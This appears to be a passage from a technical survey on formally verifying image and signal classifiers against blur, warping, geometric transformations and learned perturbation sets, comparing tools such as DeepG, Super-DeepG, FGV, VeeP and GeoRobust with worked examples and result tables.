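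Brückner and Lomuscio tested the method on ResNet18, a network with 11.7 million parameters, using 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. Every query ended in a proof or a counterexample within the 30-minute limit. For box blur with a 3-by-3 kernel, they proved 46 of the 50 images robust at up to a fifth of full strength and 32 at up to full strength. With a 9-by-9 kernel at up to full strength, they proved 10 images robust to box blur and 40 to sharpening. On handwritten digits, the results for motion blur varied greatly with its direction. With the largest kernel at full strength, 36 of 45 properties held at 90 degrees and only 13 at 135 degrees.

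An earlier method instead lets each pixel vary independently between the smallest and largest values in its neighbourhood. When Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented it, it proved nothing on any of their benchmarks, even with 3-by-3 kernels. Its task was harder, though, because a proof would have covered every kernel of that size with weights between 0 and 1.

### Structural robustness

Duong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, apply the idea to sound and heart recordings as well as images. They call a network structurally robust if its answer stays the same when a coordinated change alters many inputs. Their tool, VeriS, represents such a change as an input encoder with one parameter, z.

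The simpler of their two classes of change, called position-invariant, uses the same kernel at every position. For blur, the encoder is the one Brückner and Lomuscio had already used. An echo is encoded the same way. With the kernel (1, 0, 0.5), the signal (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (1, 2.5, 4, 3). The encoder adds z times the difference, (0, 0.5, 1, −1), to the original signal.

Position-varying changes give each output its own set of weights. Duong and colleagues test one example, time warping, which speeds up some parts of a recording and slows down others. Output i takes its value from position i + zcᵢ of the original signal, where cᵢ is a fixed offset. That position usually falls between two samples, so the encoder gives sample j the weight max(0, 1 − |i + zcᵢ − j|). For example, if output 3 has an offset of 0.4, its value at full strength (z = 1) is 60 per cent of sample 3 plus 40 per cent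 of sample 4.

Because of the absolute value in this formula, existing verifiers solved none of the 1,944 warping problems in their original form. VeriS rewrites |k| as ReLU(k) + ReLU(−k) and merges neighbouring multiplications and additions into single layers. The verifiers then solved 947 of the problems. The two versions compute the same function, but verifiers have tighter relaxations for ReLU than for the absolute value.

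VeriS solved 4,289 of 5,508 problems (78 per cent) within time limits of 30 seconds for filters and 60 for warps. Of these results, 3,529 were proofs (64 per cent of all problems) and the rest were counterexamples. VeriS solved 94 per cent of the filter problems and 49 per cent of the warp problems. Warping requires a weight for every pair of output and input positions, and each weight takes three ReLUs. A sound recording of 4,000 samples therefore needs 48 million neurons, compared with 41,000 for the filter problems.

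Splitting the range of z worked much better than splitting on ReLUs. With α,β-CROWN, it solved 95 per cent of the low-pass filter problems, compared with 39 per cent for ReLU splitting. A method based on separate ranges for each input produced no proofs on these problems. It reported counterexamples in 3,546 of 3,564 cases, but Duong and colleagues class them as spurious because they violate the filter's constraints.

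### Freeing the kernel

Encoding blur with a single parameter makes robustness to it easy to verify but covers only a narrow set of images. All the kernel weights must change in proportion, and mixing horizontal and diagonal blur does not produce blur at an angle between them. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026), therefore give each kernel weight its own parameter. Their method can also add independent noise to every pixel.

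This larger set contains many more failures. Across five groups of networks, combining free kernels with noise produced counterexamples in 65 to 99 per cent of cases, while one-parameter kernels produced them in at most 53 per cent. To keep the comparison fair, the team counted only counterexamples that scored as close to the original image on a measure of visual similarity.

Some of these failures may come from changes in brightness rather than blur. The team's 5-by-5 kernel covers every motion from 0 to 45 degrees with eleven free weights, each between 0 and 0.2. Their sum can range from 0 to 2.2, but the weights of a real blur sum to 1, so the set includes images that are far too dark or too bright. The VeriS paper warns of spurious solutions for this reason. The added noise also gives every pixel its own parameter, which removes the advantage of a low-dimensional input.

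### Choosing where to split

Even an exact encoder usually needs input splitting. If the range is split into equal pieces, they all have to be short enough for the hardest part, which wastes time on the easy parts. Repeated halving wastes time on long pieces that fail to verify. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) introduces VeeP, which predicts a good length for each piece from the previous pieces.

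VeeP starts at the unchanged image and works outwards. For a piece of length δ, it predicts two quantities:

margin ≈ a + b·exp(cδ)

speed ≈ k·δ·exp(−qδ)

The margin is the verifier's lower bound on the correct class's score minus its highest upper bound on any other class's score, so a positive margin proves that the correct class scores highest. The speed is the length proved per unit of time. A longer piece adds more to the length proved, but it can also require much more work from the verifier. The predicted speed peaks at δ = 1/q.

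After each piece, VeeP fits both curves to the most recent results and chooses the length with the highest predicted speed among those with a positive predicted margin. On one ImageNet photograph, with brightness changes up to 0.2, it started with preset pieces of 0.0001 and 0.001 and then chose 0.0028. A bad prediction slows verification but cannot produce a false proof, because the verifier still checks every piece. When a piece fails, VeeP tries a shorter one. If a piece of length 0.00001 fails, VeeP treats the network as not robust there.

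Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared the three splitting methods using the same verifier and encoders. The target was the smallest change at which a grid search found a misclassification. Over 14 combinations of network and change, most with a limit of 90 minutes, VeeP verified on average 96 per cent of the distance to the target in 29 minutes. Splitting into equal pieces reached 73 per cent in 62 minutes, and halving reached 74 per cent in 54 minutes.

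The averages combine very different results. For brightness on a small digit classifier, all three methods proved at least 98 per cent. For hue on an ImageNet classifier, VeeP proved 78 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for equal pieces and 25 per cent for halving. On two of the networks with no time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as halving and 10.2 times as fast as equal pieces. VeeP currently handles at most two kinds of change at once.

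### What the designer has to supply

For each new change, the designer first needs a correct formula, since a verifier cannot detect an encoder that computes the wrong thing. The VeriS team tested that z = 0 returns the original input and z = 1 gives the full change. The same test exposes an error in a worked example in their paper, where the signal is (1, 2, 3, 4) and the second output has an offset of −1.3. At z = 1, the definition gives 0.7, but the example's simplified formula, 1 + |1 − 1.3z|, gives 1.3.

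The designer also chooses the parameter range, and so decides which changes should leave the classifier's answer the same. The average hue bound of 2.31 for traffic signs corresponds to 139 degrees, enough to turn a red sign green. The verifier cannot determine whether a classifier should give the same answer for a green stop sign, because that depends on facts about traffic signs.

Finally, the encoder must be in a form that the verifier supports and be small enough to store. Semantify-NN implements its colour encoders as fully connected layers, which have a weight for every pair of input and output. For ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen calculated that one such layer would take up more than 60 gigabytes. Nearly all of its weights are zero, so they used sparse layers, which store only the nonzero weights.

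## Hand-specified encoders for rotation, scaling and shear

Unlike colour changes, rotation, scaling and shear move the picture across the pixel grid, so a pixel in the new image takes its value from a different part of the old one. The formula for that value is still known, but the value is a jagged function of the transformation's parameter, such as the angle of rotation. Linear bounds fit such a function badly unless the parameter's range is small, and the methods in this section differ mainly in how they deal with this poor fit.

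### How a rotated pixel gets its value

The computation works backwards from the new image. For each pixel, the program finds the point in the original image that the rotation moves to that position. If u and v are the pixel's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre, a rotation by the angle θ has the source point

u′ = u cos θ + v sin θ

v′ = v cos θ − u sin θ

For scaling by a factor of 1 + λ, the source point is (u/(1 + λ), v/(1 + λ)). For a horizontal shear γ, which slants the image, the source point is (u − γv, v).

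The source point usually falls between pixels, so the program interpolates. The standard rule, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, where each pixel has the weight

max(0, 1 − horizontal distance) × max(0, 1 − vertical distance).

Suppose the source point is 0.3 of a pixel to the right of one pixel and 0.2 below it. That pixel's weight is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent. Its right-hand neighbour gets 24 per cent, the pixel below gets 14 and the diagonal one gets 6.

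As the angle grows, the source point moves along a circle. For the pixel ten places to the right of the centre, the source point is (10 cos θ, −10 sin θ). In an image of horizontal stripes one pixel high, alternately black (0) and white (1), with a black stripe through the centre, this point reaches the middle of a white stripe at 5.7 degrees, a black one at 11.5 degrees and another white one at 17.5 degrees. The pixel's value is therefore 10 sin θ up to 5.7 degrees, 2 − 10 sin θ from there to 11.5 degrees, and 10 sin θ − 2 from there to 17.5 degrees. It rises, falls and rises again, with a sharp corner at each turn.

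Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* that interpolation is continuous but not smooth where the source point passes from one group of four pixels to the next. A pixel's value, as a function of the transformation parameter, can therefore have a kink at each of these crossings. Pixels far from the centre have the most kinks because their source points travel farthest. In a 28-by-28 image, the source point of a corner pixel travels ten pixel widths during a 30-degree rotation.

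Shear is much easier to encode than rotation. Each source point stays in its own row, so only the horizontal weights change, and the pixel's value is exactly piecewise linear in γ. With a shear of up to 2 per cent on a 32-by-32 image, no source point moves by more than a third of a pixel, and the only bend is at γ = 0. Scaling is harder than shear but easier than rotation. Its horizontal and vertical weights change together, so the pieces between the bends are curved.

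### Rotation as a layer in Semantify-NN

Mohapatra and colleagues put rotation into Semantify-NN as a layer in front of the classifier. They use a different interpolation rule, in which a pixel's weight is 1 minus its straight-line distance from the source point, or zero beyond a distance of 1. The layer then divides the weights by their sum, which gives four weights of 60, 26, 14 and 0 per cent for the source point in the example above.

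Since the image is fixed, each weight depends only on the angle. The layer treats each weight as a custom activation function, which needs linear bounds. A 28-by-28 image has 784 × 784 = 614,656 pairs of source and output pixels, each with its own function. Such a function is zero for most angles and can rise to 1 within a narrow range.

Bounding each weight separately also ignores the constraint that the weights sum to 1. Between 0 and 17.5 degrees, either of two white stripes can supply the example pixel's whole value. Separate bounds allow both to do so at once, which would make the pixel twice as bright as white.

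One remedy is ordinary input splitting, with a separate run of the verifier for each piece, which Mohapatra and colleagues call explicit splitting. Rotation would have needed about 40,000 pieces because the weight functions are far from linear even over two degrees.

Implicit splitting also cuts the parameter range into pieces, but uses them only to compute the range of each neuron's input. At every layer, the verifier computes this range for each piece and merges the results, keeping the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit. The merged range is narrower than the one a single pass without splitting would give. The verifier then builds the matrices of linear bounds, the most computationally demanding step, once for all the pieces instead of once per piece.

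This still counts as a single pass, so the convex hull theorem applies, and a proof must also cover every average of the rotated images. Mohapatra and colleagues suggest this is why extra implicit pieces stop helping after a while. In a test on ten digit images with intervals of 3 degrees, they certified an average of 0.9 degrees with 15 implicit pieces and 30 degrees with 20 pieces. With intervals of half a degree, eight pieces were enough to certify 50 degrees.

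They therefore combined the two methods, using explicit intervals of 0.5 degrees, each split into 100 implicit pieces. A proof up to 46 degrees then takes about 92 runs. The table shows, in degrees, the average angle certified and the average angle at which a grid search found a failure. As in the colour experiments, each proof rules out only one randomly chosen wrong class.

| Network | One pass, no splitting | One pass, 10 implicit pieces | Both kinds of splitting | Failure found at |
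|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.627 | 2.515 | 46.24 | 51.42 |
| Digits, convolutional (LeNet) | 0.171 | 0.652 | 43.33 | 48.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.006 | 0.033 | 14.81 | 37.53 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008 | 0.042 | 10.65 | 30.81 |
| Traffic signs, 4 layers of 256 | 0.041 | 0.206 | 31.53 | 33.43 |

For digits and traffic signs, the proofs reach at least 89 per cent of the angle at which a failure is known. For CIFAR-10 they reach less than 40 per cent, so it is unclear how the larger CIFAR-10 network behaves between about 15 and 38 degrees.

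### DeepG bounds each pixel as a whole

DeepG, which Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, bounds each pixel's value directly instead of bounding the weights separately. For each pixel, it computes two linear functions of the parameters, one below the pixel's value and one above it. For a rotation, these are two straight lines in θ. The verifier's input set contains every image whose pixels all lie between their lines for some shared θ. This set keeps much of the dependence between pixels, but it also contains surplus inputs in the gaps between the lines.

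The striped image shows how DeepG finds an upper line for angles from 0 to 10 degrees. DeepG first samples some angles, in this case 0, 5 and 10 degrees, where the pixel's values are 0, 0.872 and 0.264. A linear program then finds a line that is nowhere below the samples and has the smallest average distance from them. Several lines tie here, including the flat one at 0.872.

That line is wrong for some angles between the samples, because the pixel reaches 1 at 5.7 degrees, where no sample was taken. The second step computes a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change. Here the limit is 0.175 per degree, because the line is flat and the source point moves ten pixels per radian.

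The third step uses this limit to place the line above the pixel's value at every angle in the range. Suppose DeepG cuts the range into ten pieces of 1 degree and evaluates the pixel at the middle of each. The highest value it finds is 0.958, at 5.5 degrees, which is 0.087 above the line. The value can rise by at most another 0.087 within half a degree of a midpoint, so DeepG raises the line by the total, 0.174, to 1.046. With a hundred pieces, it would raise the line only to 1.007. DeepG keeps halving the piece with the largest possible error until that error is within a chosen tolerance.

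Sampling therefore affects only how tight the bounds are. A bad set of samples produces a line that must be shifted further, but the Lipschitz step still makes the final bounds sound. Balunovic and colleagues describe the bounds as asymptotically optimal. The method works for any composition of the transformations.

### Piecewise linear bounds

A single pair of lines can still be a poor fit. Between 0 and 11.5 degrees, the example pixel goes from black to white at the halfway point and back to black. The best lower line is 0 throughout, and an upper line has to pass through or above the peak, so the band between them is as large as the plain range from 0 to 1.

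Batten and colleagues bound the pixel's curve above by the minimum of q lines and below by the maximum of q lines, with q = 2 in the experiments. For the example pixel, one upper line rises to the peak and the other falls away from it, which removes half of the band. Each line is fitted to part of the range but must hold over all of it, so the allowed region stays convex. The same Lipschitz argument then makes the bounds sound. More lines bring the region closer to the convex hull of the curve but never inside it. The benefit is largest for curves with one sharp corner and shrinks when the curve rises and falls many times.

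The team used Venus, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, to compare one line with two on 50 digit images, without splitting the range and with a 30-minute limit. On a convolutional network, two lines raised the share of images certified from 20 to 48 per cent for rotations of up to 10 degrees, from 18 to 50 per cent for shear and from 0 to 10 per cent for scaling. Two lines made little difference on a small two-layer network. That network misclassified images after such small changes that only tiny ranges were worth testing, and the pixel curves are nearly straight over a tiny range.

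Some counterexamples in this experiment may be surplus inputs, images that fit between the single lines but that no shear produces. For shear on the two-layer network, Venus reported counterexamples for 80 per cent of images with single lines, but proved 26 per cent robust with two. If both tests used the same images, at least three images had both a counterexample and a proof, so their counterexamples must be surplus inputs.

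A stronger verifier can matter more than a tighter input set. For small rotations combined with shear on CIFAR-10, DeepG with its original verifier certified 54.2 per cent of images, while Venus certified 65.0 per cent with single-line bounds and 66.0 per cent with two-line bounds. Batten and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the verifier.

### Super-DeepG

DeepG is slow because it solves a separate linear program for every bound of every pixel, and its repeated halving is hard to run in parallel. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) replaced both steps with calculations that a graphics processor (GPU) can do for all pixels at once. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wants to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

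Super-DeepG's replacement for the linear program uses the fact that the best line below a set of samples touches at least one of them, since otherwise it could be moved up. For each sample, Super-DeepG assumes that the line passes through it and works out which slopes keep the line below the others. These slopes form an interval, and the best one is at one of its ends, so a short formula finds it. Super-DeepG then picks the best of these candidate lines, which is as good as the one the linear program would find.

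For the correction step, Super-DeepG cuts the range into equal pieces from the start and checks them all in one pass. With enough pieces, this guarantees the same precision as DeepG's halving. It wastes some work on easy parts of the range, but this adds little time on a GPU.

Cohen and colleagues ran both tools on the first 100 test images with matching settings. In the table, "correct" is the percentage of images the network classified correctly before any change, and times are in seconds per image.

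| Change | Piece size | Correct | Certified, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | Time, DeepG | Time, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotation up to 30° | 1° | 98 | 98 | 98 | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| Digits, rotation up to 30° | 6° | 98 | 86 | 86 | 48.38 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 1° | 74 | 65 | 65 | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% | 1% | 79 | 69 | 75 | 248.13 | 0.83 |
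| CIFAR-10, shear up to 2% | 2% | 72 | 69 | 69 | 278.29 | 0.71 |

The shear row used only two pieces, one on each side of zero. Every pixel is exactly linear in the shear on each piece, so hardly any of the remaining loss comes from the input set.

The speed-ups of up to 526-fold are partly due to hardware, because DeepG has no GPU version and ran on an older processor. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) also tested DeepG on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees. DeepG also certified 65 per cent of images there, but took 78 seconds per image instead of 2,390. Super-DeepG is about ten times as fast as DeepG was in that test.

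When bounds can be computed as quickly as Super-DeepG's, splitting the transformation range into smaller pieces is a better use of time than tightening the bounds. Batten and colleagues argue for tighter, piecewise linear bounds because every additional piece of the range requires another run of the verifier. With pieces of 6 degrees on the digit rotations, their method certifies 91 per cent of images to Super-DeepG's 86, but takes 28.3 seconds per image to Super-DeepG's 1.14. With pieces of 1 degree, Super-DeepG certifies 98 per cent, which is every image the network classified correctly, in 0.40 seconds per image. The times for the piecewise linear method are the published ones, measured on a different machine.

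Even with splitting, many larger images remain uncertified. On a network for TinyImageNet, a data set of small photographs in 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18 per cent of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, though the network classified 59 per cent correctly. The network was not trained for geometric robustness.

### Interval bounds fast enough for training

Yang and colleagues went much further in using bounds that are fast to compute and splitting the parameter range into small pieces. Their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) ignores the dependence between pixels and bounds each one with a range of values. It computes the range of source points, then the range of each interpolation weight, and multiplies the weight ranges by the pixel values.

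They work through an example in which a 3-by-3 image is scaled by up to 2 per cent in either direction. The source point of the top left pixel lies between 0.98 and 1.02 pixels from the centre, both horizontally and vertically. The pixel's own weight is then between 0.96 and 1, the weight of each of its two neighbours is between 0 and 0.02, and the centre's weight is at most 0.0004. If the pixel's value is 0.55 and the others are about 0.5, these bounds put the new value between 0.53 and 0.57. The upper limit cannot be reached, because the new value is a weighted average of four pixels and none of them is brighter than 0.55. The bound is again loose because the weights are bounded separately.

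FGV is fast because source points and weights depend on the transformation but not on the image, so it computes them once for a whole batch of images. It also stores only the weights that can be nonzero, usually under 1 per cent of the total. For a batch of 256 digit images, Semantify-NN's algorithm took 33 seconds to compute rotation ranges, while FGV's took 0.003 seconds.

At that speed, the verifier can run in every training step. Yang and colleagues use it this way in Certified Geometric Training. For each batch of training images, the method picks a random angle from the permitted range and combines two losses. The first is the ordinary loss on the images rotated by that angle. The second is the loss in the worst case that FGV cannot exclude over a small interval around the angle. It is computed by setting the correct class's score to its lower bound and every other class's score to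 its upper bound. Training starts with the ordinary loss alone and gradually raises the weight of the second loss to one half, while the interval widens. Because the angle changes each time, training eventually covers the whole range.

For digit rotations of up to 30 degrees, FGV certified 94.2 per cent of 10,000 images on a network trained this way, at 0.00045 seconds per image. DeepG certified 86 of 100 images on a conventionally trained network, at 19 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees, each method, with its respective type of network, certified 65 of the same 100 images. The specially trained network classified 80.5 per cent of unchanged images correctly, compared with 71.2 per cent for the conventionally trained one.

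These results depend on both the training and the verifier. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, FGV certified 89.8 per cent of digits on the specially trained network but none on a network trained on randomly shifted and deliberately difficult images. DeepG certified 77 of 100 images on a network trained in the second way, so FGV's failure there was due to its loose bounds rather than a lack of robustness in the network.

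Smaller pieces do not make up for this. On a CIFAR-10 network without the special training, Cohen and colleagues found that FGV certified no more than 23 per cent of images, even with pieces of two millionths of a degree and 443 seconds per image. Super-DeepG certified 65 per cent in under 2 seconds with pieces of 1 degree. In exact arithmetic, FGV would certify nearly all of those images with small enough pieces, so rounding errors are a likely cause of the plateau. On a network trained for FGV, both tools certify 63 per cent in about a second, FGV with 100,000 pieces and Super-DeepG with 1,600.

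Yang and colleagues also trained a network to predict a car's steering angle from a camera image, and bounded its prediction for image rotations of up to 2 degrees. With ordinary training, the certified range covered all 180 degrees of possible steering angles, so it ruled out none of them. With certified training, the range was 5.4 degrees wide on average, and the average error on unchanged images fell from 6.1 to 5.4 degrees.

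### GeoRobust searches by querying the network

Every method described so far in this section is sound, so a proof holds for every angle in the range under the encoder's definition of rotation.

GeoRobust offers a weaker guarantee but works on much larger networks. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) query the network as a black box to search for the combination of transformation parameters with the lowest margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The search starts with one box covering all allowed parameter values. At each step it cuts the most promising boxes into three along their longest sides and queries the network at the centre of each new box. A box is promising if the margin at its centre is low or if the box is large enough to contain a low margin elsewhere.

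For networks whose output cannot change arbitrarily fast, the search gets as close as desired to the worst case given enough steps. With n parameters, the error after T steps is below K(T + 1)^(−1/n), where K is the true Lipschitz constant of the margin. But nobody knows K for a large network, so the user can't use this bound to decide when to stop.

GeoRobust instead estimates a lower bound from the steepest slope between the points it has queried, and counts an image as verified if that estimate is positive. The true slope can be steeper. For example, the striped pixel has the same value at 0 and 11.5 degrees but turns white in between, so querying only those two angles would give a slope of zero. GeoRobust, unlike DeepG, can therefore count an image as verified when it is not robust.

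GeoRobust's search works well in practice when there are few parameters. On digits and CIFAR-10 with one parameter, its verified rates equalled those of a grid search in all five tests. Like any test, a grid search can overstate robustness but not understate it. For ResNet50, a standard classifier of full-size photographs, Wang and colleagues combined rotations of up to 20 degrees, 10 per cent scaling and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels. GeoRobust and the grid search each found 46 per cent of images robust, while random sampling missed some failures and gave 49 per cent. GeoRobust takes a few seconds per image.

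The team then tested 18 such classifiers on this combination. For some of them, many images were neither misclassified under GeoRobust's attack nor counted as verified. One version of ResNet50 classified 54 per cent of images correctly under attack, but only 31 per cent had a positive estimated bound.

Randomised smoothing methods also scale well, but their guarantees hold only with high probability. Yang and colleagues note that these guarantees apply to a smoothed version of the network, which can require up to 10,000 evaluations to classify each image.

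### Choices hidden in the formula

A designer who specifies "rotation by up to 30 degrees" still has to settle several details, and a proof holds only for the version they choose.

One of the two interpolation rules above gives a diagonal neighbour 6 per cent of the weight and the other gives it none, so they produce different images at the same angle. A proof for one rule therefore does not cover the other.

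Padding determines what fills the corners that a rotation leaves empty. Semantify-NN extends the pixels at the border, while DeepG and FGV use black by default. The choice also affects scaling. In the 3-by-3 example, shrinking the image by 2 per cent moves the source point of the top left pixel just outside the grid, so the pixel's value falls from 0.55 to 0.53 with black padding but stays at 0.55 with extended borders. FGV can handle other kinds of padding if the program enlarges the image first and crops the result.

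The order of operations matters when changes are combined. For example, a horizontal shear of 0.2 followed by a quarter turn anticlockwise moves the point one unit above the centre to (−1, 0.2), while the opposite order moves it to (−1, 0). Batten and colleagues apply brightness after interpolation, so any black padding gets brighter along with the picture. If they brightened the image before rotating it, the padding would stay black.

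A printed formula can differ from its description. Wang and colleagues combine rotation and scaling in one matrix, but as printed, the scaling factor multiplies the cosines and not the sines. With a factor of 1.1 and an angle of 20 degrees, this matrix rotates by 18.3 degrees and scales by 1.089. The rotation formula that Cohen and colleagues print puts the centre of rotation half a pixel from the middle of the image, both horizontally and vertically. At 30 degrees, this shifts the result by more than a third of a pixel.

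## Learning an encoder from pairs of images

A formula for adding snow to a photograph of a street sign would need the position of every flake and the light it scatters, which the photograph doesn't contain. Similarly, computing how a room would look under a different lamp requires the shape and material of every surface. For changes like these, a designer can collect examples and train a generator on them. Wong and Kolter (2020) developed this method in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, and Wu and colleagues later used it to construct verifier queries.

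Each example pairs an image x with a changed version x̃ of the same scene. The pairs need no labels and no record of how strong the change is. Collecting them can still take a lot of work, such as photographing the same street in two kinds of weather. If a program can already make the change, pairs are easy to generate, and a learned copy of the program is useful when the original's steps are hard to analyse. For example, *GSmooth* (2022) fits an image-to-image network to a known transformation and computes its guarantee for that network.

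### The conditional variational autoencoder

A clean image of a sign can have many snowy versions. A network trained with squared error to predict x̃ from x alone would output their average, a blurry image. The generator therefore needs a second input, a latent code z, that determines which version to produce.

Wong and Kolter train the generator as part of a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which consists of three networks. The posterior network, a latent encoder, takes both images and outputs a normal distribution over codes, with a mean μ(x, x̃) and a standard deviation σ(x, x̃) for each of the k numbers in the code. The prior network takes only the original image and outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which describe the codes to expect when the changed image is unknown. The generator g(z, x) takes a code and the original image and produces a changed image.

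In each training step, the program draws a random code from the posterior distribution for a pair, runs the generator on it and compares the result with x̃. Training adjusts all three networks to maximise

E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] − KL(posterior ‖ prior),

where the average E is over codes from the posterior. This quantity is a lower bound on the log-probability of x̃ given x. The model treats the generator's output as the centre of a normal distribution with variance 1 in every pixel, so the first term is minus half the squared error, less a constant.

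The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the posterior distribution is from the prior. For one number in the code, with posterior mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ and prior values μ₂ and σ₂, it equals

½ [σ₁²/σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/σ₂² − 1 − ln(σ₁²/σ₂²)].

This term is zero if the two distributions agree, and ½ if they have the same width but their means are one standard deviation apart. Without it, the posterior network could place the code for each pair anywhere, and the prior network's output would not indicate where. This matters because the posterior network needs x̃ as input, so only the prior network and the generator can be used on a new image.

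The learned perturbation set is then

S(x) = { g(μ(x) + σ(x)·u, x) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε }.

The vector u ranges over an ordinary ball of radius ε, which the prior network adapts to each image by scaling it by σ(x) and shifting it by μ(x). To choose ε, Wong and Kolter compute the distance from the prior mean to the posterior mean, in units of σ(x), for every pair in a validation set. They take the largest distance, so one unusual pair can determine ε for every image, but they prefer a set that is too large to one that leaves out real changes.

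The centre of the ball, u = 0, gives a changed image from the middle of the range the prior network predicts, whereas zero in a hand-specified encoder gives the unchanged image. The set need not contain the original image.

### What a good set should contain

Wong and Kolter define two properties of a learned set. One is the necessary subset property, which a set S(x) has for a pair (x, x̃), with error at most δ, if it contains an image x′ within distance δ of x̃. If S(x) contains no such image, x̃ is a missed input.

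The sufficient likelihood property concerns random samples from the set. Codes are drawn from the prior distribution, cut off at radius ε, and each code gives a probability density for x̃. The property holds at level δ if the average of these densities is at least δ. If only a tiny part of the ball reproduces heavy snow, the set has the necessary subset property for a snowy image, but random samples used to train a classifier will hardly ever contain heavy snow. A verifier also searches that tiny part, so the necessary subset property is the relevant one for verification.

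Neither property limits surplus inputs. The set of all possible images, for example, has the necessary subset property for every pair, with no error. The training objective doesn't limit them either, because it controls only an average. Wong and Kolter give the example of a function that is zero except for a spike near the centre. As the spike gets taller and narrower, the function's average tends to zero while its maximum grows without bound. A generator could likewise have a low average error and still produce a bizarre image at some code in the ball.

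### Theorem 1

The theorem connects the training objective to the necessary subset property. It assumes that, for a pair (x, x̃), training has reached

E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] ≥ R and KL(posterior ‖ prior) ≤ ½(K₁ + … + K_k),

where ½Kᵢ bounds the divergence in the i-th number of the code. Choose any α between 0 and 1, and let r be the radius of the ball that holds a share 1 − α of a k-dimensional standard normal distribution. Then there is a code z with

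‖(z − μ(x))/σ(x)‖ ≤ Br + √(K₁ + … + K_k)

‖g(z, x) − x̃‖² ≤ −(2R + m ln 2π)/(1 − α).

Here m is the number of pixel values, and B is the largest ratio of posterior to prior standard deviation that the Kᵢ allow. The first line bounds the required radius ε of the set, and the second bounds the error δ. R implies that the average squared error is at most −(2R + m ln 2π).

The proof assumes that the average squared error is at most 0.9 and that 90 per cent of the posterior's codes lie within r of its mean. At least one of those codes must then have an error of at most 1, because otherwise they alone would push the average above 0.9. The proof then bounds this code's distance from the prior mean. Converting r from posterior to prior standard deviations multiplies it by at most B, and the two means are at most √(K₁ + … + K_k) apart.

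For example, with a code of two numbers and K₁ = K₂ = 0.02, r is 2.15 and B is 1.10, so the code is within 2.37 + 0.20 = 2.57 of the prior mean. As training improves, the radius approaches r and the error approaches zero, though Wong and Kolter warn that real autoencoders may never reach this limit.

The theorem is much weaker for the trained networks. The CIFAR-10 model has codes of about 500 numbers and an average KL divergence of 69.3. For a pair with that divergence, the bound on the radius is above 42 even if the ball has to hold only half of the distribution, but the set used has a radius of 28. So the theorem explains why the training objective is sensible, but the evidence that this set contains the real changes has to come from measuring its error on test pairs.

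The theorem also does not cover every unseen image. Its assumption is about a particular pair, and checking it requires the changed image, which is not available for future snowfall. The average loss on test pairs can be low even when the error on some pairs is large, and it is little evidence about kinds of snow missing from the data. Even when the assumption holds, the set is only guaranteed to contain an image close to x̃, and a classifier may classify the two differently. Wu and colleagues accept that the theorem's conditions may fail in practice.

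### Three settings

Wong and Kolter first tested the method on handwritten digits with a change they call rotation, translation and skew, which rotates a digit by up to 45 degrees either way, scales it by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and places it at random in a 42-by-42 image. Formulas for all these changes exist, so the method can be checked against a known answer. A model trained with one changed version per digit matched the coverage of a model that received new versions throughout training.

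The second setting uses 12 computer-generated corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs, including snow, frost, fog, JPEG compression and four kinds of blur, all at the highest severity. This gives 600,000 pairs. Making the clean photograph the x in every pair reduced the radius the set needed to 28, from 34 when both images could be corrupted.

In this model, distance from the centre corresponds to the type of corruption. A radius of 5 includes defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but excludes snow, frost and fog. A classifier that is robust up to radius 5 is therefore robust to certain kinds of corruption rather than to mild forms of every kind.

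The third setting, the only one without a formula, uses a data set of about a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. None of these conditions counts as the unchanged one, so Wong and Kolter paired the photographs of each scene at random.

### Robust training with the learned set

A learned set can replace the usual pixel box in adversarial training. For each training image, the program takes seven gradient steps within the ball to find a code that makes the classifier's loss large, then trains the classifier on the image generated from that code. Augmentation is a simpler alternative that trains the classifier on images generated from random codes.

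The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The "new" column covers three corruptions that were absent from training. The last three columns give accuracy under an attack that searches the learned set, within the given radius, for a code that causes a mistake. Those radii cover a quarter, half and three quarters of the corrupted images' codes.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | New | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
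|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random codes | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Adversarial codes | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

(The paper's text compares 66 per cent for adversarial codes at radius 3.9 with 17.8 for corrupted images, but the second figure belongs to radius 10.2.)

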